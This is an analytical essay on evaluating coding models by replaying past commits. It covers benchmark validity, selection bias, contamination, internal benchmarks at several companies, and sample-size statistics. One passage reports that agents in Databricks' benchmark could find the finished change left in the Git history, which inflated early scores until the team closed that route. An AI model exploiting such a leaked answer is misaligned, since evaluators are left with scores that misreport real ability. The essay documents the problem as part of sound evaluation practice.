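Chong and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the amount of code a model has to read. Files averaged 1,317 lines when GPT-4o succeeded and 4,972 when it failed, while functions averaged 50 and 106 lines respectively. Differences this large would rarely arise by chance, and the two smaller models showed a similar pattern, though the difference in function size was less certain for Qwen3-Coder. Very short files and functions also had lower success rates, perhaps because they gave the models too little information. The researchers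 recommend keeping files under 603 lines and functions under 56.

The largest files come from the largest projects, which may be harder for other reasons, and this weakens the evidence for those limits. Code for video formats or encryption, for example, requires specialist knowledge that code for a list or a hash table does not. Comparing files within one project removes most of this problem, and the study's figures allow that comparison for FFmpeg. GPT-4o got 6 of 37 changes right in the smaller files (16%) and 4 of 38 in the larger ones (11%). With so few successes, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

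For wolfSSL, a simpler explanation is that the files were probably too long to fit whole in GPT-4o's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-4o*, gives the limit as 128,000 tokens. The longest wolfSSL file in the study has 125,527 lines, so it would fit only if the average line were about one token long. Even the median file would fit only at about five tokens per line, which is very short for C. Chong and colleagues do not explain how they handled files this long.

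The type of change also seemed to matter. GPT-4o got 13 of 25 features right (52%) but only 56 of 187 bug fixes (29.9%), although the fixes were shorter. The researchers suggest that fixing a bug is harder because the model has to understand the existing function and find the fault. That is plausible, but the features and fixes are spread differently across the projects. FFmpeg and wolfSSL supply 95 of the fixes and only 2 of the features, while jansson, one of the two easiest projects for GPT-4o, supplies 11 of the features.

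The gap between 52% and 29.9% is mostly a difference between projects, because leaving out FFmpeg and wolfSSL removes most of it. In the other six projects, GPT-4o got 47% to 49% of fixes and 48% to 57% of features right. These are ranges because the study doesn't give separate results for FFmpeg's two features.

### Commits before and after the knowledge cutoff

Chong and colleagues point out that a model may have seen old commits and their solutions during training, an advantage it lacks when a developer asks for help with a new bug. To check whether this affected the results, they split the FFmpeg commits at May 2024, which they give as GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff. GPT-4o got 7 of the 45 earlier changes right (15.6%) and 3 of the 30 later ones (10%). The researchers conclude that it struggles with commits made after its cutoff.

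The numbers are too small to support this. The usual 95% interval for the difference is

$$0.156 - 0.100 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.156 \times 0.844}{45} + \frac{0.100 \times 0.900}{30}}$$

which runs from about −10 to +21 percentage points. The data fit a large advantage on older commits, but they also fit no advantage or a moderate disadvantage. Two more correct answers among the later commits would have reversed the order.

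The cutoff date is also doubtful. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) puts the end of the pre-training data at October 2023, and OpenAI's developer page gives 1 October 2023. That page also dates the first version of the model to 13 May 2024, so the researchers may have mistaken the release month for the cutoff. However, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a January 2025 update moved the cutoff of the GPT-4o in ChatGPT from November 2023 to June 2024. Chong and colleagues do not name the version they used, but they chose GPT-4o partly because it was available through OpenAI's API, which makes the October date more likely. If that date is right, some of their "before" commits would not have been in the training data, which would tend to hide a real effect.

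With the October date, all 22 wolfSSL commits fall after the cutoff, since the earliest is from December 2023. GPT-4o still got three of them right, and one of the three was identical to the developers' fix. This is relevant to the researchers' claim that many successes came from "parroting" changes in the training data. Twenty of GPT-4o's 69 correct changes matched the human version exactly, but two competent programmers will often write the same one- or two-line fix. The deque fix, for example, can hardly be written another way.

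The study's other evidence is that GPT-4o's answers came with 16 citations of public code. Five pointed to copies that still contained the bug, and in those cases the bug remained in GPT-4o's answer. This suggests that existing code influenced some answers, though in these five cases it made them worse. A convincing test for memorised solutions would need more commits from before and after a well-documented cutoff, with the two groups similar in difficulty.

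### Older models with one attempt

GPT-4o was almost two years old when the study appeared, and OpenAI had retired it from ChatGPT two months earlier, though software developers could still use it. The other two models were more recent but small enough to run on a laptop. The researchers drew the broad conclusion that language models cannot yet contribute effectively to production code, but the models they tested were well behind the best of April 2026. That conclusion is hard to defend today given Claude Opus 5's near-perfect score on the revised SWE-Bench Pro, although that benchmark uses different tasks and grading.

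Allowing the models only one attempt also lowered their scores. Of GPT-4o's 143 wrong changes, 29 used names that did not exist and 15 were empty. An agent that compiled its code and checked its diff would notice either problem immediately. Solving all 44 of these tasks would have raised GPT-4o's success rate from 33% to 53%. The other 99 wrong changes included 76 attempts at the wrong solution and 14 partial fixes. An agent would often have had to write a test that reproduced the bug to catch these, because the project had none.

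In another respect, the models had an easier job than a programmer usually does, because the prompt named the function to change. A programmer starting from a user's complaint about FFmpeg would have to find that function in more than a million lines of code.

The method is now more useful than the scores, which come from older models. Chong and colleagues have published their framework, and it can be switched to another model by changing a network address, so someone could repeat the 212 tasks with a current model. Reading the changes would again be the slow part, and there is no good way to skip it with these test suites.

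## Why past commits may be more relevant than short programming exercises

A benchmark score is relevant to a task if it predicts success at that task. For a team that wants a model to maintain an online shop, a benchmark is relevant if models that score higher on it also maintain the shop better. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) call this predictive validity in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*. They distinguish it from face validity, which requires only that a measure plausibly represents the skill. Commit replay has strong face validity because somebody once needed each change, but its scores could still be poor predictors of how well a model does the team's work.

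A task's difficulty is separate from its relevance. A contest problem about counting paths through a huge network may defeat most programmers, but a model's success on it is weak evidence of how well the model would do a team's work if nobody on the team needs such an algorithm. A commit that corrects "recieve" in an error message is real work, but every current model would get it right. A benchmark made of such commits would look realistic but give every model the same score, so it couldn't help the team choose a model.

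Researchers often measure this kind of prediction with Spearman's rank correlation. They rank n models by benchmark score and again by the outcome they care about, and take the difference $d_i$ between each model's two ranks. If there are no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings of models agree completely, near 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. With five models, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.9. A high correlation helps a team pick a model, though the benchmark score may still overstate how often that model will succeed.

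### The argument in five premises

The case for commit replay is that a model which makes many past changes correctly will probably make a team's future changes correctly too. This inference needs five premises:

1. The chosen commits are a fair sample of the work of interest. Otherwise the score may be accurate for those commits and still be a poor guide to the team's own work.
2. The task statement carries what the developer knew. If it leaves something out, a failure may show only that the model lacked information. If it gives too much away, a success may not carry over to ordinary requests.
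3. The model has not seen the answer. If it has, it may simply have recalled the change, and the score is no evidence that it could make a new one.
4. The tests accept correct changes and only those. False accepts make the score too high and false rejects make it too low. Both can also change the ranking, because they need not affect all models equally.
5. Success on single commits predicts success in continuous work. Otherwise the score supports giving a model separate changes that people review, but not leaving it to develop a project for months.

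None of these conditions has to hold perfectly, because replay only has to predict real work better than short exercises do. Exercises can do well on three of the five, since their writers can state the whole task, keep it away from models until the test and check the answers thoroughly. But exercises are a poor sample of real work, because hardly any programmer spends the day writing isolated functions, and exercises contain no continuous work. The case for replay therefore depends heavily on whether past commits are a better sample.

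### What a repository adds to a single function

In a self-contained exercise like those in HumanEval, a model would only have to write `parse_duration` itself. In a replay, the model first has to find the function, and perhaps notice that a second copy in the settings code has the same bug. It should also report bad input the way the rest of the project does, use the library versions the project has installed, and keep "1h30m" working.

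*PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the surrounding code matters. It removed code from 58 open-source projects in five languages and had models write it again. The tasks are not replays of commits, but the new code had to work inside the project. Working from the request alone, GPT-5.4 wrote 48.8% of 2,324 functions correctly. With RepoCoder, which retrieves related code from the project and adds it to the request, it wrote 71.7% correctly. The share that built successfully rose from 63.5% to 85.4%, so much of the gain came from fitting the function to the code around it.

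Larger tasks were harder. When the researchers removed a project's entire implementation and left only its structure and interfaces, the best agent's version passed every test for 31.0% of the projects. Most commits are far smaller, but the result suggests that a model can write individual functions well and still struggle to make many of them work together.

### How selection changes the sample

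The rules for choosing commits favour small, tidy bug fixes. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) report that 87% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. Reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the project would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%. They expected only three tasks to take more than four hours.

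Those estimates may be too low. Engineers working for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to complete four tasks from the group estimated to take under 15 minutes. The changes were small, though, averaging 5 lines in that group and 14 in the next.

Brand and Denain attribute this mainly to the filters. Keeping only merged pull requests that also edit tests favours isolated bugs, and human screening then removes unclear issues that a developer might have solved with more context. The filters make grading more reliable, but they remove much of the vague and unfinished work that programmers deal with every day. They also exclude rejected and abandoned changes, so the sample contains only problems that somebody solved.

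The choice of projects narrows the sample further. Five projects supply over 80% of SWE-bench Verified, and half of its issues date from 2020 or earlier. Newer collections cover other languages, but most of the replay datasets listed in the 2026 survey *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* contain only Python.

A company's bugs can differ from those in SWE-bench. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared SWE-bench with 2,000 bug fixes from Google's issue tracker, filtered on similar principles. Almost all the SWE-bench patches changed fewer than 100 lines, but only about 40% of Google's did. Google's fixes also touched more files, and their most common languages were Java and C++. Google's bug reports contained fewer clues about where to look. Only 18% included two or more terms that resembled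 names in the code, such as `parse_duration`, compared with about 60% in SWE-bench.

The size comparison may exaggerate the difference. Rondon and colleagues also state that 90% of bug fixes in a broader set of Google patches are under 150 lines, which suggests that the 2,000 they sampled were unusually large.

Benchmarks with the same label can also contain different work. Shayanfar and colleagues profiled the reference patches of 2,487 tasks from five Python benchmarks on three measures. Spread describes how widely a change is distributed across files and directories. Centrality combines the edited code's links to other modules, how often it has changed recently and how complex it is. Novelty is the share of changed lines that are additions:

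$$\text{Novelty} = \frac{\text{lines added}}{\text{lines added} + \text{lines deleted}}$$

The deque fix replaced one line with another, so its novelty is 0.5. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three measures. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite, which both consist mostly of bug fixes, differed on all three.

These differences matter because agents handle some kinds of change better than others. In all six combinations of model and harness that Shayanfar and colleagues ran, resolved tasks tended to have lower spread and centrality than unresolved ones. A benchmark that favours small, isolated changes will probably overstate success for a team whose changes are scattered across the core of its product. The researchers advise teams to calculate the same measures for their own completed changes. They also recommend listing changes that lack tests or a written request as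 gaps, because omitting them without saying so could make the evaluation easier than the real workload.

Arithmetic can correct part of the bias. If $w_k$ is the share of a team's work that is of kind k, and $r_k$ is the model's resolved rate on that kind, the rate to expect on the team's work is

$$R_{\text{team}} = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) reports separate resolution rates for 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. DeepSeek V4 Flash resolved 56.2% of the fixes and 43.0% of the features, while Qwen3.7 Plus resolved 54.7% and 45.5%. DeepSeek would lead by 54.5% to 53.5% if 87% of the tasks were bug fixes and the rest features, but Qwen would lead by 47.8% to 46.3% if three-quarters were features. Gaps this small could come from chance variation between runs, but they show how the mix of tasks alone can change which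 model ranks higher.

Reweighting a benchmark can't account for work it leaves out, and programmers use models for a lot of work that never becomes a testable commit. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. The most common specific request, at 18.2% of prompts, was to explain existing code or behaviour. Creating new code and debugging made up 12.1% each. In a quarter of the sessions, the human wrote all the code that was committed. These figures are rough, because a language model classified the prompts and the developers were early adopters who had agreed to public logging.

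Collecting tasks directly from developers does not avoid the selection problem. For *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers recorded 2,672 cases in which a developer accepted a model's edit to selected code. They dropped most programming languages, near-duplicates and trivial edits, and then found many of the remaining tasks impractical to test. Only 109 tasks, about 4%, remained. Of these, 22% were bug fixes and 70% added or modified features, which is still a very different mix from SWE-bench Verified's.

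### Issue reports and everyday requests

A replay often takes its task statement from an issue, which people usually write so that a stranger can understand it. Kim and colleagues compared the statements in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro with 718 opening requests from the SWE-chat sessions. In 88% of the SWE-chat requests, the developer stated only the problem, sometimes with a minor addition such as a link. The same was true of only 7% of the benchmark statements.

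To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to shorten and reword 381 benchmark tasks so that they resembled the real requests, and left the code and tests unchanged. The resolved rates of all seven models they tested fell, by an average of 6.4 percentage points. They did not test the strongest available models, which may be better at working out what a user wants.

Leaving the desired behaviour out of a request lowered success on bug fixes by 8.0 points on average across the four models tested, while casual wording alone had no consistent effect. For `parse_duration`, "2h returns 0" describes the problem, and "it should return 7200" describes the desired behaviour. *Saving SWE-Bench*, an earlier paper by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, also turned benchmark tasks into user-style requests, but Kim and colleagues point out that it changed several features of the text at once, which makes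 their effects hard to separate.

The rewriting changed the models' scores more than their ranking. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second and the other six kept their relative order, which gives a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two versions. MiMo's rise is uncertain, because Kim and colleagues report that it gained a significant 3.7 points relative to Qwen3.7 Plus, but the averages in their results imply a gain of only 1.5.

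Developers can also add details after their first message, which this experiment did not allow. Adding details later does not necessarily make the work easier for a model. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) used a simulated user who began with incomplete instructions, revealed the requirements gradually and requested revisions. The strongest models resolved roughly half as many tasks in this setting as with the original instructions.

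### Evidence that scores predict useful work

There is little direct evidence on how well either exercises or past commits predict a model's usefulness to developers, and most of it concerns the weaknesses of exercises. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave 1,642 developers an editor extension that offered code completions from two models at a time and recorded which one they accepted. The resulting ranking of ten models had correlations of only −0.15 to 0.10 with LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, three benchmarks with fixed sets of problems. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, which is based on people's votes between chatbot answers, was 0.62.

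With ten models, a correlation below about 0.65 could plausibly be due to chance, so even the higher figure is uncertain. The developers' choices are also an imperfect measure of how useful the code was, because the median decision took seven seconds. Other comparisons have found somewhat closer agreement. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), the correlation between users' votes and BigCodeBench results was 0.43.

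*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) compares exercises with replay. It covers ten base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text and code but have not yet had the further training that makes them useful as agents. For each model, it compares scores on short tasks with the SWE-bench Verified score of the finished model that developers later built from it.

| Test of the base model | What the model does | Correlation with later SWE-bench Verified score |
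|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Writes a short function | −0.39 |
| MBPP | Writes a short function | 0.09 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solves contest problems | 0.46 |
| CRUXEval-O | Predicts a program's output | 0.76 |
| RepoBench | Completes code using other files in a project | 0.83 |

With only ten models, the negative figure for HumanEval could easily be chance, so it is no reason to prefer models that do badly on it. The results are weak partly because the scores were close together. MBPP scores ranged only from 67.2% to 86.0%, while the finished models' SWE-bench scores ranged from 38.8% to 80.6%. The study's outcome is a replay score, so the results show that writing short functions is a poor predictor of replay, but not whether replay predicts everyday work.

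A US government export ban made it possible to test whether developers get more work done with a model that scores higher on benchmarks. The ban cut off access to Claude Fable 5 from 12 June 2026 until 1 July, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scores 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro and Opus 4.8 scores 69.2%. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed the pull requests of 297 Fable 5 users before, during and after the ban. The study used a control group of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5 to subtract changes that affected everyone on the same days.

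The share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3). Hua also studied 1,208 developers who switched models at one of five ordinary upgrades. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to 0.2), although the newer models scored about 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. The number of pull requests merged per week did not clearly change either.

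These results are weaker evidence against replay than they seem, because the merge rate had little room to rise. Before Fable 5's release, its future users already had 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the authors merged 95% themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. Fable 5 fails about 35% fewer SWE-Bench Pro tasks than Opus 4.8. If it also reduced unmerged pull requests by 35%, the merge rate would rise by about 2.6 points, which is well within Hua's interval.

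The upgrade results are harder to explain this way, since their interval excludes even a half-point rise. But the developers chose whether to switch, and subtracting the change among those who did not switch widens the interval to between −3.1 and 0.9 points. Merge rates also do not measure how much time the developers saved.

Hua suggests that developers mostly delegate tasks that the older model could already do. If so, SWE-Bench Pro may measure a real difference on harder changes that these developers rarely delegated. The benchmark would be a poor sample of the work they delegate, but a team that delegates harder changes might still benefit from the stronger model.

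The argument needs a comparison of how the same models rank by short exercises, by replay and by the value of their later work, but none of these studies makes it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the evidence for a team testing models on its own work as "the thinnest in the chapter", with one benchmark from production work and one practitioner's account to support the practice. The preference for replay therefore rests mainly on what its tasks contain, and much less on evidence that its results predict the value of later work.

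### The case for synthetic exercises

Synthetic exercises give researchers much more control than past commits do. Someone can write ten versions of a problem that differ only in length, or only in the number of special cases, and find the point at which a model starts to fail. Researchers can't adjust the difficulty of a past commit in this way. Failures are also easier to interpret in a short exercise because they have fewer possible causes, whereas a model that fails a replay may have looked in the wrong file, misunderstood the request or written bad code. Kim and colleagues recovered some control in replay by varying the request and keeping the code fixed, but this worked only for tasks whose original statements contained every kind of information they wanted to remove.

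Researchers can also write new exercises on the day of a test, so that no model has seen them. HumanEval lost this advantage when its problems became public. The tests can also be more thorough than those that come with most real commits, because the writer of a small function knows exactly what it should do and can check it on thousands of generated inputs. For `parse_duration`, a short program could produce every duration up to 100 hours along with the correct answer.

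Short tasks can also measure models that are too weak for replay. When Yu, Bukharin and colleagues ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, five resolved none of the issues. The sixth resolved 20.2%, but its finished version ranked fourth of the six. The researchers think it was probably more familiar with the format of agent work rather than better at coding. A company deciding which base model to develop further would learn very little from those scores. An artificial task can still be relevant. CRUXEval-O, in which models predict a program's output, was much more informative, even though programmers are rarely asked to do this by hand.

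The cost of running models is no longer a strong reason to avoid tasks larger than short exercises. Yang and colleagues paid about 2 cents for each function GPT-5.4 wrote and about 26 cents for a whole project it generated with an agent harness. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of a programmer's time. Setting up old projects and checking their tests costs more than running the models.

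These advantages matter little to a team choosing among the strongest models if all of them solve nearly every exercise. But synthetic tasks can be longer and harder than those in HumanEval. The 113 tasks in DeepSWE, which people wrote from scratch for 91 open-source projects, require substantial changes to existing code and come with hand-written tests. Berndt and colleagues found nine coding benchmarks in the release reports for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Only DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, appeared in all three. SWE-Bench Pro appeared only in the Claude Opus 5.5 report.

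## Testing models on an organisation's own codebase

A software team can avoid much of the sampling problem by testing models on its own past commits. The tasks then use the team's languages, libraries and conventions, and the mix of tasks can match its programmers' daily work. The code is also usually private, so the solutions are less likely to be in a model's training data.

The codebase can affect a score as much as the model does. In the first SWE-Bench Pro results, Deng and colleagues found some repositories on which every model resolved fewer than 10% of tasks, and others on which some models resolved more than 50%. A model's average score across the 11 public projects is therefore a poor predictor of its score on another codebase. Deng and colleagues advised companies to trust results on their own repositories over any public score.

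### Pull requests at Databricks and Fullscript

*Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase*, by Gaba, Mathur and colleagues, describes how Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing data, tested coding agents by replaying its own merged pull requests. More than 3,000 engineers wrote those pull requests, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Databricks' Internal Coding Benchmark*. The company kept recent, human-written changes that had good tests and stayed within a few modules. It then rewrote each description to state the goal and remove any explanation of the solution.

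Databricks rewrote some of the tests by hand, including one that had required an exact string. It then used its build system to find every test that depends on the edited files, and ran them all. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request edited, so the Databricks check is more likely to detect breakage elsewhere in the codebase.

Some early scores looked too good. When the team read the records of those runs, it found that the finished change was still in the Git history, where an agent could look it up. The team now disconnects the working copy from the repository during each run. Using private code makes it less likely that a model memorised the answer in training, but an agent can still find an answer left on the disk.

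In the July 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 87% of the tasks at $1.94 per task, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 81% at $2.09. Sonnet was cheaper per token but used 1.9 times as many tokens. Gaba and colleagues describe GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, as statistically tied with Opus at $1.28 per task, but they do not give the number of tasks, so readers cannot check this claim. Databricks offers a gateway for switching between models, so it gains if customers conclude that they need several.

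Fullscript, which runs a platform for health practitioners, built a smaller benchmark to choose tools for its developers. It covers one service, which turns patients' lab results into draft interpretations. The engineers sorted six months of merged commits by the part of the service each one changed and weighted the tasks to match, giving extra weight to risky changes to data formats.

The set has 36 tasks. In 23 of them the model writes code, and hidden fail-to-pass tests check it. The other 13 cover code review, planning and questions about the repository, because much of the developers' work never becomes a commit. The grader compares these answers with a hidden checklist, and an Anthropic model judges free text. Fullscript also gives each attempt a mark out of 100 for how much work it would save an engineer. An attempt that breaks a clinical safety rule gets zero, even if its tests pass.

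Each model attempted each task once in each of two comparisons. The second was run without "skills", which are optional packs of instructions and tools for the agent.

| Model | Resolved, usual setup | Resolved, skills off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 of 36 | 24 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| GLM-5 | not run | 20 of 36 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | not run | 15 of 36 |

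Sonnet led Opus by one task in the first comparison and trailed it by two in the second. Fullscript acknowledges that the variation between runs exceeds the gaps between models. Most of the routine tasks were too easy to distinguish the Claude models; for example, all of them solved every task on recommendation logic. The differences came from a few harder tasks, such as changes to data formats, where Opus resolved two of four and Haiku none.

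Fullscript made Sonnet its default because it cost less than half as much as Opus. The choice is sensible if the two models perform about equally well, but 36 tasks are too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

### Scoring an assistant against the next commit

TensorZero's *Automatically Evaluating AI Coding Assistants with Each Git Commit* describes a way to evaluate models using commits without restoring old code or running tests. TensorZero makes open-source software that passes an application's requests to language models and records them. Its engineers recorded the requests that Cursor, their code editor, sent to models. Whenever an engineer commits, a program takes the models' answers since the previous commit and measures how closely their code matches the code the engineer kept.

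The program first converts the code into syntax trees, in which each node is an element such as a function, a variable or an operation. The distance D between two trees is the smallest number of nodes that someone would have to insert, delete or relabel to turn one into the other. If an answer contains m pieces of code with trees $t_1, \dots, t_m$, and S is the set of all subtrees in the code the commit added, the answer's score is

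$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \min_{s \in S} \frac{D(t_i, s)}{|t_i|}$$

where $|t_i|$ is the number of nodes in $t_i$. A score of 1 means that every piece appears unchanged in the commit.

This takes little effort and works in any project, but it measures what an engineer kept, not whether the code works. In code with 200 nodes, changing `<` to `<=` is a single relabelling and lowers the score by 0.005 points, although that change alone may fix a bug. If an engineer commits a wrong answer without reading it, the answer gets a perfect score. Chen and colleagues rejected resemblance as a measure for HumanEval because of similar problems.

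The only results come from the work of TensorZero's chief technology officer, on which GPT-4.1 did worse than o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models date from early 2025. The company calls the results preliminary and gives no sample size. It also notes that a fair comparison has to assign models to requests at random. Otherwise an engineer might save the difficult requests for a favourite model, which would make that model look worse.

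### CursorBench

Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, ranks models on its own benchmark, CursorBench. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) explains that the benchmark draws on Cursor Blame, a tool that traces committed code back to the request that led an agent to write it. The tasks can therefore keep the short, vague wording that developers use. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* mentions one that consists of an error report from a crashed program and the word "fix".

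Tracing requests from commits probably favours work that some agent could at least partly do, because if an agent failed and the developer gave up, no committed code leads back to the request.

CursorBench began with edits, refactorings and bug fixes, and later versions added planning, code review and questions about a codebase. Version 4.0, from September 2026, added longer problems. In early November, Claude Opus 5.5 led Cursor's table with 57.8% at its maximum effort setting, compared with 52.9% for Gemini 4 Argon and 41.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At a lower effort setting, Opus 5.5 scored 56.0%, and the cost per task fell from $13.43 to $3.97. By 16 November, the best score on LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) was 60.4%. Cursor has since replaced version 4.0.

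Cursor sells its own model, Composer, so it has an interest in the results of CursorBench. Anthropic, whose models lead the table, calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because its editor supports all the major models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on several independent benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but beat both on CursorBench at default settings. Cursor may have fitted the model to its customers' work, which would benefit them, or only to the benchmark. On version 4.0 of CursorBench, however, Composer 2.5 scored only 27.7% and came 73rd of 81 combinations of model and effort setting.

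### OpenAI's internal pull requests

OpenAI replays its employees' pull requests to find out whether its models could take over the work of its own research engineers. It reports the results in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The agent gets a prompt describing what to do and a copy of an OpenAI repository from before the change, and hidden unit tests check the result. People wrote the prompts, the tests and some hints.

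In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 succeeded on 44% of attempts and o4-mini on 39%. It did not let the models browse the web because it feared that internal code would leak. It had also corrected faulty grading on a minority of the tasks, which it estimated might raise earlier models' scores by 1 to 5 points. The description of the test does not include its size.

In December 2025, GPT-5.2-Codex, a version for programming, scored the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking. By March 2026, OpenAI was running nearly the same procedure under the name Monorepo-Bench. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did only slightly better on it than the models before them. According to the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI moved to other tests partly because Monorepo-Bench was becoming saturated, meaning that scores were nearing the maximum. GPT-6 Astra scored 78% on one replacement, which contains 41 bugs from OpenAI's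 research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve.

A team outside the company that developed a model gets some protection from contamination, because the developer has probably never had access to the team's code. OpenAI owns both the code and the models in this test, so the protection depends on whether it chose to train the models on that code.

### The commercial set of SWE-Bench Pro

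SWE-Bench Pro allows a rough comparison between public and private code because it includes a commercial set of 276 tasks. In September 2025, GPT-5 resolved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the commercial ones. Claude Opus 4.1 resolved 22.7% and 17.8% respectively. Deng and colleagues took the lower commercial scores as a sign that models are worse at new problems in commercial code, and called those scores a more realistic measure of generalisation.

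Either contamination or chance could produce such a gap. GPT-5's drop of 8.2 points has a 95% interval of about 3 to 13 points, and Claude's drop of 4.9 points has one of about −0.5 to 10. Both intervals are probably too narrow, since tasks from the same codebase tend to succeed or fail together.

The two sets also contain different projects. Scale AI reports that models did better on Go and Python than on JavaScript and TypeScript, and that success fell as changes grew to cover more lines and files. Models would score lower on a set with more TypeScript, larger changes or poorer documentation even if they had seen none of the code in either set. Someone would have to match public and private tasks on these features to isolate the effect of contamination.

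The comparison is also old. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking had scored 55.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, more than twice GPT-5's public score. The gap could be quite different for current models.

### How many commits are enough

Before building anything, a team can estimate how many commits it needs. At a resolved rate of 60%, the usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points for 50 commits and about 7 for 200. Halving the margin takes four times as many commits. With Fullscript's 36 tasks, the margin is 16 points.

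Comparing two models takes fewer commits if both attempt the same ones, because a hard commit then counts equally against both. Suppose that out of 100 commits both models solve 47, model A alone solves 18, model B alone solves 8 and neither solves the other 27. Only the 26 commits on which they differ help to separate them. With a = 18, b = 8 and n = 100, the difference and its standard error are

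$$d = \frac{a-b}{n} = 0.10 \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(a-b)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{26-1}}{100} = 0.05$$

Model A leads by 10 points, with a standard error of 5 and a 95% interval from 0.2 to 19.8. If each model had attempted a separate set of 100 commits, the standard error would have been 6.9.

The interval barely excludes zero, and an exact calculation gives weaker evidence of a difference. If the two models were equally likely to win each of the 26 commits, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time. A hundred commits are enough to detect a large gap between models, but they give only weak evidence for a 10-point lead.

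Detecting a smaller gap takes far more commits. If the models still differed on 26% of commits but the true gap were 5 points, a team would need about 800 commits for an 80% chance of detecting it. Databricks measured a gap of 6 points between Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. If the two models' failures were unrelated, a team would need about 285 tasks to reduce the margin of error to 6 points, or fewer if the models tended to fail on the same tasks.

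The same method applies to harnesses. Fullscript ran one Sonnet model on 36 tasks in two harnesses, and it resolved 18 in Claude Code and 22 in a minimal harness named pi. The outcomes matched on 30 tasks, so the model must have resolved five of the other six only in pi and one only in Claude Code. Two equally good harnesses would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time, so pi's 11-point advantage could easily be luck.

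All these figures hold only if the commits are independent. Ten commits to the same feature often require the same understanding, so a sample spread across the project provides more information than a run of neighbouring commits. Repeating each attempt reduces the effect of random variation between runs, which Fullscript saw even with its models set to minimise randomness, but it does not make up for having too few commits.

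### The costs of an internal replay

Old builds take a lot of work to restore, and a private project may also need an internal package server that the company has since switched off. Databricks chose recent changes so that the tasks would reflect current practice, which also avoids most broken builds. A company that merges thousands of changes a day can do this, but a team of five may not have 200 suitable commits from the past year.

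Thin test suites, which let through many wrong changes in the study by Chong and colleagues, are a harder problem. A team can drop commits without good tests, but the remaining sample then comes from the best-tested parts of its code. It can also write new tests, as Databricks did for some tasks, but it has to pay for the programmers' time.

Nobody outside the organisation can check the results. Epoch AI lists CursorBench scores, for example, but copies them from Cursor's leaderboard, which doesn't include the number of tasks or an explanation of the grading. The lack of outside checks matters little to a team choosing a tool for itself, but more when a company publishes a ranking that includes a product it sells.

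Gaba and colleagues write that any team with a backlog of merged pull requests already has a benchmark that no model has trained on. But unless the team runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it has to send its code to the model's provider, so whether this holds depends on the provider's contract. If the provider may train on what customers send, the first test can make the same commits unsuitable for testing its next model. A team whose programmers use coding agents every day has mostly taken this risk before the replay begins.

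Six months of commits also gradually stop representing current work, so Fullscript plans to draw new tasks from its history at intervals. However, models have written a growing share of newer commits. Databricks left out changes that AI had generated entirely, which keeps the reference patches human but omits a growing part of what the company produces. The remaining changes may also be unusual, for instance because programmers thought them too delicate to give to a model.

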